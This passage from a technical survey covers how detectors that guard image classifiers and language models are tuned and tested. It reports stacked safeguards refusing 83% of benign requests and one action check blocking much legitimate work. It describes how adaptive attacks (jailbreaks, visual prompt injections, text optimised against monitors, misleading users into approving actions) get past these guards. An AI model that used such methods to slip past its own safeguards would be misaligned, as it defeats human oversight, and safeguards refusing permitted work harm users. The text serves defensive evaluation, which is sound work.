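Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tuned their detector much more carefully. For each layer of a trained classifier, they computed the average feature vector μ of every class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score of an image x at that layer is

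M(x) = max over classes of −(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

where f(x) is the image's feature vector. This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, a distance that counts a deviation as larger when clean images rarely vary in that direction. A low score means that the image looks unlike every class.

The detector computes a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on clean and attacked images, using 10% of the test images, and chose the remaining hyperparameters by nested cross-validation within that 10%. They evaluated the detector on the other 90%. This is a sound way to split the samples.

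They also checked whether a detector tuned on one attack could recognise others. When they fitted the weights only on a simple single-step attack, the area under the ROC curve for a stronger attack on CIFAR-10 was 93.9%, compared with 95.8% when they fitted the weights on that stronger attack. For another attack, on images of house numbers, the area fell further, from 95.7% to 72.2%.

An older detector in the same comparison overfitted its tuning attack far more severely. It combines the classifier's confidence with an estimate of how densely clean images surround the input. When Lee and colleagues tuned it on a multi-step attack, its area under the ROC curve for that attack was 96.8%. When they tuned it on the single-step attack, the area for the multi-step attack fell to 3.1%, meaning it rated an altered image as more normal than a clean one about 97% of the time.

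Holding out an attack type this way is a useful check, and it would have exposed the older detector's weakness. But none of the four attacks in these tests took the detector into account, so they are a static attack set. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) describes an attack that also targets the detector and succeeds up to 80% of the time against what appears to be the Mahalanobis detector. That paper proposes a rival detector, so its authors had a reason to want the attack to succeed.

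More recent evidence supports this. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector with a 5% false positive rate catches every altered image when the attacker ignores it. When the attacker adds a small penalty for being detected, the detection rate falls to zero and the attack still succeeds at least 99% of the time. The same images evade a second detector fitted on different data, so the attacker doesn't need the exact weights. The changes to these images are much larger than those Lee and colleagues studied, so the experiment doesn't directly re-test their result. Researchers still use the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026).

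### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a new defence also tested it with an adaptive attack of their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from papers accepted at leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and found a stronger attack on every one. The table compares some of the originally reported figures with those from the re-tests, at the same attack budget. The figures are accuracy under attack, except in the first row.

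| Defence | Reported | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that adds noise and watches the class scores (detection rate) | 71.4% | 0% |
| Classifier checked by adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors that also classify | 55% | 37% |
| Classifiers trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Classifiers combined through an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% |
| Averaging over mixtures with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |

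The first detector works because common attacks leave recognisable traces. Some attacks make the classifier far more confident than it is on clean images. Others stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the answer back. The detector sets a threshold for each pair of classes and catches both kinds of attack. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their class scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class, which left neither trace. The final detection rate was 0%, lower than the detector's false positive rate.

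The adversarially trained detectors did best. Their designers had tested them so carefully that Tramèr and colleagues expected them to withstand attack. Each class has its own detector, and an image passes if the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The designers' attack had tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, although fooling one is enough, so it wasted much of its budget. Attacking one class at a time worked better, but still left 37% accuracy in the stronger version. Doubling the number of steps and using ten starting points lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

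The thirteen defences weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't show that every published defence fails. But mistakes in the re-tests are unlikely to explain it, because Tramèr and colleagues offered their altered images to all the designers, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the findings.

### Attacks have hyperparameters too

An attack has a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a quantity to minimise, and a poor choice of any of them makes the defence look better. The classifiers trained to disagree are a clear example. Their designers had run several attacks, but most were close variants of one another and took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

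| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Attack with the designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starting points | 7% |
| A second attack of a different kind | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who had looked only at the number of steps would have concluded that 10% was the true figure. Even when an attack stops improving with more steps, a different attack may do much better.

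Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, tuned an attack automatically. The attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image, so a single run gives the whole security evaluation curve. They made 12 versions of the attack by pairing three loss functions with several ways of choosing the steps. For each version, they tried 32 combinations of the remaining settings. They spread the first eight over the possible range and chose the other 24 using a statistical model of the results so far. The best combination was the one with the smallest median change.

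They did this separately for 12 of the most robust public image classifiers, all adversarially trained. For the nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, they tuned the attack on 4,096 images and scored it on a separate 1,000. The version that ranked first in tuning reduced accuracy on every classifier more than the default attack did, by 2.6 percentage points on average and by between 1.9 and 3.9 points on individual classifiers. The largest difference was between 63.5% accuracy under the default attack and 59.6% under the tuned one.

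These reductions are small compared with those in the table above, probably because little of the 12 classifiers' accuracy comes from masking. When a defence removes most evading images, a better-tuned attack finds only a few more. But 2.6 points can easily exceed the gap between two settings in a search, so testing with a default attack could still rank them in the wrong order.

Mura and colleagues also compared their attack with a widely used one that adjusts its own step size, and they report that theirs did better on 10 of the 12 classifiers. But for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, that count uses whichever of their three best versions did the most damage on the scoring images. The version that ranked first in tuning did better on seven of the 12, equally well on one and worse on four. The choice of version matters when deciding which attack is better, but a defender testing a detector can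 use the best result from any version, because an input that evades the detector is a real failure however the tester found it.

Randomised detectors are an exception, because an input may get through once by luck. One of the thirteen defences misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so anyone who kept resubmitting the same image would eventually get it misclassified. The tester should therefore run each altered input several times and report how often it gets through.

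Tuning one version of Mura and colleagues' attack on 128 images took about four and a half minutes on one graphics card, compared with seven seconds for a single run. At that rate, tuning all 12 versions would take less than an hour, which is little computing time compared with a search that trains hundreds of detectors.

### How much effort is fair

A defender who tries 169 settings of the detector but only one default setting of the attack biases the result towards the detector. Matching the number of trials on each side is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between detector settings. For example, a very large or very small gamma can slow the attack down, so 50 steps may be far too few even if they are enough for other settings. It is fairer to run the attack on each detector setting until more steps stop helping, even if some settings need ten times as many.

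Testers also need to build the defence well, because a badly rebuilt detector makes an attack look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because no code was available. They found the network that reads inner layers very hard to train, so they tried various optimisers, hyperparameters and starting weights and attacked the best version they could get. Tramèr and colleagues mostly avoided having to rebuild defences by using the designers' own code and trained models.

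The tester also has to stay within the attack budget that the defender claims to withstand, provided the budget makes sense. One of the thirteen defences supposedly kept over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker changed 55 pixels. Earlier research found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit, so no classifier should be expected to do so well.

It is less clear whether software can do all this without an expert. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could fully evaluate a defence. The best automatic attack of the time had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied. It only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely, and it couldn't be applied directly to detectors. Mura and colleagues' method automates the choice of settings, but a person still has to decide what the attack should minimise, which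 is where most of the thirteen original evaluations went wrong. The 2020 argument was about tools that run a fixed set of attacks, so it may not apply to AI agents that can read a detector's code and write a new attack for it.

### Training the detector on attacks aimed at it

If detectors fail because they were trained on attacks not designed to evade them, an obvious remedy is to train them on attacks that are. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports that its detector was vulnerable to an attack that targeted it, but became robust after a few epochs of training on new attacks generated during that training.

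Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) tested this approach more widely, under the name RADAR, in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. The detector is a separate network, so the image classifier is unchanged and loses accuracy only through false alarms. At each training step, an attack alters a batch of images to fool both the classifier and the current detector. The detector then learns from both the altered and the clean images.

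The tests covered six network designs on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers and 50 classes of ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Before this training, the detectors were almost perfect against an ordinary attack, but two adaptive attacks evaded them with average success rates of 84% to 99% across the datasets, at a 5% false positive rate. After the training, those averages fell to between 0% and 2%.

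These are very good results, but the test attacks were close to the one used in training. One of the two adaptive attacks had generated the training images. The other comes from the same earlier paper and has the same two goals, differing mainly in how it switches between them. RADAR did best by a wide margin in a comparison with four other detectors, but it was also the only one trained on the attack used for the comparison.

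Attacks on RADAR also do worse as their budget grows, which suggests that they are not thorough, since a larger budget allows every change a smaller one does. Accuracy under attack rises from 99.2% with a budget of 0.01 to 99.8% with a budget of 8/255, about three times as large. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one of the attacks succeeds up to 17% of the time at some budgets, apparently the small ones. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 could make the same small changes, so for at least one detector the true success rate at 16/255 is probably well above the 5% or less that Lapid and colleagues measured with that attack.

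There are two likely reasons. The detectors trained on images with large changes, so they may recognise large changes best. The attack's step size was 0.03, nearly half the budget, which may also be too coarse to find subtler changes. Lapid and colleagues show that the attack stops making progress after a few steps on a RADAR detector and interpret this as robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern.

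The closest comparison to RADAR is the set of adversarially trained detectors that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested. Those detectors also learned from attacks generated during training and did well in their designers' own adaptive tests. Their accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37% in the re-test, a large loss but a better outcome than most of the other defences had. RADAR seems likely to offer some real improvement over an ordinary detector, but its figures of nearly zero are not settled until someone with no stake in it has attacked it with a finer step size and with methods that don't use gradients.

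### The final test, step by step

The defender freezes the detector's weights, hyperparameters, threshold and any input processing before the test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares the last adaptive attack on a finished defence to scoring a model on test data. If the defender changes the detector in response to the result, the attack has become part of the tuning, and the defender must test the changed detector with a new attack that accounts for the change.

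**2. The test should use an attack that played no part in tuning.** The attacker should know everything about the detector and ideally be someone who didn't build it. The attack should also differ in kind from the one used in tuning. If that one used gradients, the test should include an attack that uses only the detector's scores or verdicts. A PDF detector tuned against added keywords should be tested with an attack that edits working files.

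**3. The tester raises the effort until success levels off, then switches to another kind of attack.** Raising the effort means using more steps and starting points and tuning the step size. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends judging each input by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each evade the detector on 30% of files, with no files in common, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%.

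**4. Check for masking.** Some results are impossible or very unlikely if the attack is working properly:

- Success falls when the budget grows, as it did with RADAR.
- Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. An attacker who can change anything could submit a benign input instead. The designers of one of the thirteen defences, a detector of altered speech recordings, had reported such a result. The re-test succeeded every time, and needed only slightly more distortion than on an unprotected system.
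- An attack that takes the defence into account does no better than one that ignores it. This was the case for the defence that averages over mixtures of images.
- A single-step attack beats a multi-step one, or an attack without access to the gradient beats one that uses it.
- Two similar attacks give very different results. For one detector, two versions of the same attack succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, when the usual gap is a few points. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to a missing operation in the designers' code. Their own attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without a single detection.

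Passing these checks doesn't prove that the detector is secure, but if any check fails, the tester should repair the attack before reporting a number.

**5. Report the curve and how the detector was chosen.** Readers need the detection rate at every budget tested, with the false positive rate, the measure of change and the attacker's knowledge. They also need to know how many settings the defender tried, since a winner from 169 settings has had more chances to exploit a weak attack than a winner from six. A short table can show what the defender tuned on what. For an invented PDF detector, it might look like this:

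| Choice | Data | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| C and gamma, 169 settings | Five folds of the development set | Up to 50 added keywords |
| Threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate | 20,000 benign files held back from training | None |
| Settings of the final attack, 32 trials | Malware from the development set | Edits to working files |
| Reported curve | Test set | Edits to working files, at budgets from 0 to 100 |

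The report should also state the number of malicious files in the test. If there are 300 and the final attack fails on all of them, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because an attack with that rate would fail in all 300 independent attempts about 5% of the time.

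## Tuning detectors that guard language models

Companies that run language models now use detectors to guard them, mainly against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model follows them when it reads the text while working for someone else. Attackers can reword text almost without limit, so evaluations usually cap the number of attempts rather than how much the text can change.

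### What there is to tune

An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the response as the model writes it. Both are usually language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. An exchange classifier scores the response together with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic adopted this design after red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, obtained harmful responses that looked harmless without the prompt. Prompt-injection filters similarly check the text or screenshots that an agent, a model that uses tools, takes in from outside.

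A probe is closer to the linear SVM. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe scores these with a weighted sum, and because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

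A probe's settings include its regularisation, the layers it reads, how it combines the scores of many tokens, and its threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their probes read the layer halfway through the model, and they used a weight decay of 0.003. For each probe design, they trained probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

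Choosing the starting point this way lowered the test loss by a median of only 0.003, while moving from the simplest design to the best lowered it from about 0.06 to under 0.03. For one of the ten designs, the selected starting point did slightly worse on the test data than the median starting point. The researchers also had an automated system propose and score about 2,500 designs. Its best designs improved less on the test data than on the validation data, partly because the search had favored designs with lucky starting points. Cawley and Talbot described this same over-fitting in model selection.

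The simplest design averages the scores of all tokens, and it missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, where one harmful request barely changes the average. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3% of these attacks. The validation data contained no long prompts, so they couldn't have found this difference from validation loss alone.

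Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the language model. About 1.4% of attacks got past it, and using fewer layers consistently made it worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training, which is the same idea as keeping a malware family in a single fold. However, they used the test set to tune the weight that combines the probe's score with a second classifier's. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably had little effect on their results.

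### Setting the threshold on benign traffic

Developers usually start by choosing the highest false positive rate they will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their four systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, which is below that target. For an earlier system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a search over pairs of input and output thresholds. The developers kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within several false positive limits, one of which allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations.

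Anthropic's newest system has two stages: a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. A false alarm in the first stage only adds computing time, so the probe's threshold can be low. For an earlier two-stage version, the developers set the first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples. That choice depends on the attacks they had already collected, and a new attack that scores below the threshold never reaches the second stage.

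Kramár and colleagues instead gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error rate. They gave false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Catching five more attacks in every hundred is therefore worthwhile only if the false positive rate rises by less than half a percentage point.

The prompt-injection filter in *AgentRedBench* (2026) uses the threshold with the highest F1 score on validation data. Because F1 includes precision, a threshold chosen this way can produce too many false alarms when attacks are rarer than in the validation data.

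Defenders also need many benign samples to establish a low false positive rate. If a defender sets the threshold at the highest of m independent benign scores, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^m. This bound first drops below 5% when m is 59. Gao (2026) uses this calculation in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to decide when a threshold has enough support. Lowering the target false positive rate to 0.1% raises the number of samples needed to 2,995. Ten attempts at the same task count as one sample because they aren't independent.

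Gao tested probes on an agent facing prompt injections. One probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected goal at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors had thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but their rates on the test data were 18.7% and 20.0%.

Agents make the problem worse because one task gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a benign task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten steps produce at least one 40% of the time, and twenty steps 64% of the time. The threshold should therefore be set to limit false alarms per task rather than per step. This can make the detector miss many real cases. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe designed to detect when agents were about to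 leak information caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak when false alarms were limited to about 5% of benign episodes.

### Where the attacks come from

Researchers often reuse fixed collections of prompts that once worked on some other model, because automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled human attackers are expensive. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had been reported to have near-zero attack success.

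The Gemini probes' results differed widely even between static sets. The validation attacks were short, plain requests, with no jailbreaks or red-team prompts. The selected probe missed 8.6% of new requests of that kind, but 42.5% when another model had rewritten the requests as stories. That model rewrote each request once, without any feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could query the probe might evade it more often. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

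Anthropic compared designs using static jailbreaks and had human red-teamers test the finished systems. The red-teamers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning single attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest, over about 1,700 hours. No attack on the newest system drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

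This is a much better test than a static set, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if vulnerabilities occur independently, there is about a one in nine chance of finding no more than one. The results also depend on who does the red-teaming. No one in the paid programme for the earlier two-stage system found an attack that answered all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

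### Seven safeguards on one model

Developers often stack several detectors, hoping one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether this works in August 2026 with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each adaptive attack three times. Where a safeguard had a threshold, they set it to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

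The table shows results for four of the seven, in percent. The last column counts any benign request that went unanswered, and the unguarded model refuses 8% of benign requests.

| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests blocked | Blocked with a fixed suffix added | Blocked after adaptation to the safeguard | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
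| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 98 | 98 | 96 | 26 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 89 | 22 | 0 | 26 |
| Probe on an early layer | 21 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A defender who tested the text filter only on the fixed suffix would think it perfect. The middle-layer probe has an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 on plain requests, yet the adaptive attack lowered every score below the probe's threshold. That threshold also controlled false alarms poorly, blocking 26% of the benign requests in the table, which cover similar topics to the harmful ones. The early-layer probe separates two harmless collections of text better than it separates harmful requests from benign ones, so it mostly detects topics. A defender can run the same comparison when choosing a layer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) also criticises choosing a layer only by its score on the training distribution.

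How much the guard model helps depends on the attack. It cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard, with about a thirtieth as many trials. That attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard made little measurable difference.

Whether a second detector helps depends on how often both miss the same input. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

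p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two detectors that each miss 20% together miss 4% if ρ is 0 and 12% if ρ is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked safeguards separately and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs that didn't include the guard model. However, two runs of the same attack on the unguarded model had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any particular pair shares a weakness. The correlations also can't be used directly in the formula, which requires both detectors to receive the same prompt, because the attacker adapted the prompts to each safeguard.

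Attacking the whole stack at once avoids that problem. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, results from testing each one separately predicted that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests, but they succeeded on 57%. Against the best of the six alone, attacks succeeded on 65%. Adding the guard model to the six lowered the rate to 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model by itself.

The full stack also refused 83% of the benign requests, including 23 of the 100 that no single safeguard had refused. The guard model alone refused 26%. On a second benign set, chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, the stack refused 398 of 400. At least on this small model, the six extra safeguards therefore added almost no security and caused many more refusals of benign requests.

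Anthropic's results are more favourable to combining detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers, and that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than using either detector alone. The attacks were static. Averaging also lets the defender apply one threshold to the combined score and so hold the false positive rate at 0.1%. If instead any detector in a stack can block an input, adding a detector can raise the false positive rate but not lower it, so the defender has to set the thresholds with the whole stack running.

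### Defences for web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for two agents that browse the web. One agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacker controlled a pop-up whose text looked ordinary but whose button led to a harmful destination not visible in the screenshot. For each agent, the researchers built 180 pages from ten websites and ran each page three times.

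They first tested fixed pages, then adapted each page to each defence over at most ten rounds and tested the adapted versions. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed pages | Screenshots only, adapted pages | Screenshots and page elements, fixed pages | Screenshots and page elements, adapted pages |
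|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | – | 89.3 | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard, a detector using image statistics and phrases | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction, a check of each action against the user's task | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the agent's prompt | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

Across all the defences, adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both agents. SnapGuard's performance dropped the most. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether a pop-up is malicious.

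Most of the other defences had already failed on the fixed pages, although several reduce attack success to nearly zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the harmful goal openly. High scores on one static set didn't transfer even to another static set. Tuning can't fix some of these failures, because a detector given only the screenshot can't check the harmful destination at any threshold.

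The detectors raised no false alarms in 60 runs on harmless pages with each agent, whereas DeAction raised 5 with the screenshot-only agent and 43 with the other. Much of DeAction's protection therefore came from stopping legitimate work. Sixty runs are far too few to tell a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and attack success fell to 0% on both agents. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups in the same style rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. It had apparently learned to flag the pop-ups' appearance. The 0% also seems to have been measured on a fixed set of attack pages, so it doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against pages adapted to it. A defender who retrains on red-team data should always test the detector on both attacks and harmless content in the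 same format. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* recommends the same pairing for probes that appear to resist adaptive attacks.

### A defence that fell only from 94% to 87%

The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) lost much less under adaptive attack. The model rewrites untrusted text as plain factual statements, then labels each piece by how far to trust its source. The defence has no detector or threshold to tune, only three short prompts that tell the model how to rewrite and label the text.

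The search scored about a dozen candidate sets of prompts on both clean quality and resistance to attack. A length limit kept the prompts from overfitting to particular attack phrases. A candidate also had to resist a separate set of attacks presented differently, such as in other languages or inside table cells, and to keep at least 95% of the undefended model's quality on clean tasks.

The share of new static attacks resisted rose from 27% without the defence to 94% with it. Quality on clean tasks fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of one task out of 30. Against an attacker that adapted to the defence over ten attempts, the share resisted was 87%.

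The 87% figure represents 26 of 30 scenarios, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%, so the true drop could be more than 20 points or close to zero. The attacker was also a single mid-sized model with a small budget, whereas Nasr and colleagues spent far more effort and included human attackers. Checking candidates on unfamiliar kinds of attack is a sensible precaution and may have helped, but the experiment did not include a search without that check for comparison.

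### Restricting actions instead of classifying text

Shkolnikov also puts a fixed program between the model and any outside action. The program allows or blocks actions based on the source of each instruction and ignores its content. An exhaustive check of 8,729 configurations found no way for an untrusted source to authorise an action, and all 12 adaptive attempts to do so failed. This guarantee doesn't depend on the three prompts, but it doesn't cover the text of the answer, which an injection could still change.

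Several other systems restrict actions in a similar way. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, pointed out that most of the evidence for them came from static benchmarks, and proposed a protocol for adaptive tests. The attacker knows the policy, and the tests cover four routes:

- text optimised against the deployed monitor
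- false information about where data came from
- attempts to persuade the user to approve an action
- leaks through side channels, such as error messages

The tester reports how often a harmful action goes through, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often the agent asks the user for approval, and how much computation the defence adds. The second and third measures replace the false positive rate.

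The first run tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working on banking, Slack and office tasks. These are the averages over three runs:

| Condition | Harmful action carried out (%) | User's task completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8 | 45.2 |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2 | 27.1 |
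| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6 | 25.8 |

Progent stopped most attacks, but the agent completed 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. In the earlier checks for masking, this was a reason to repair the attack before trusting the result. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording meant to get past the policy also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template, a small part of their own protocol, and the office tasks provided no evidence because no attack on them worked even without a defence. They say the result is consistent with action limits being harder to beat, but don't claim to have established this.

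Restricting an agent's actions removes part of the tuning problem. A fixed rule has no score for an attacker to push below a threshold, and what it blocks doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. But someone still has to decide how much the rules should allow. Choosing them by how many ordinary tasks the agent completes would again be tuning on clean data, because permissive rules do well on that measure and leave more harmful actions available. In Progent, a language model writes the rules and can widen them after reading tool results, so an attacker can try to influence the rules through text.

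An attacker may also reach the goal using only permitted actions, which Narisetty and colleagues propose testing next. Some tasks require the system to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting proposed in an email to a calendar. Current systems often ask the user to approve these actions, but an attacker can try to mislead the user too, and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them closely.
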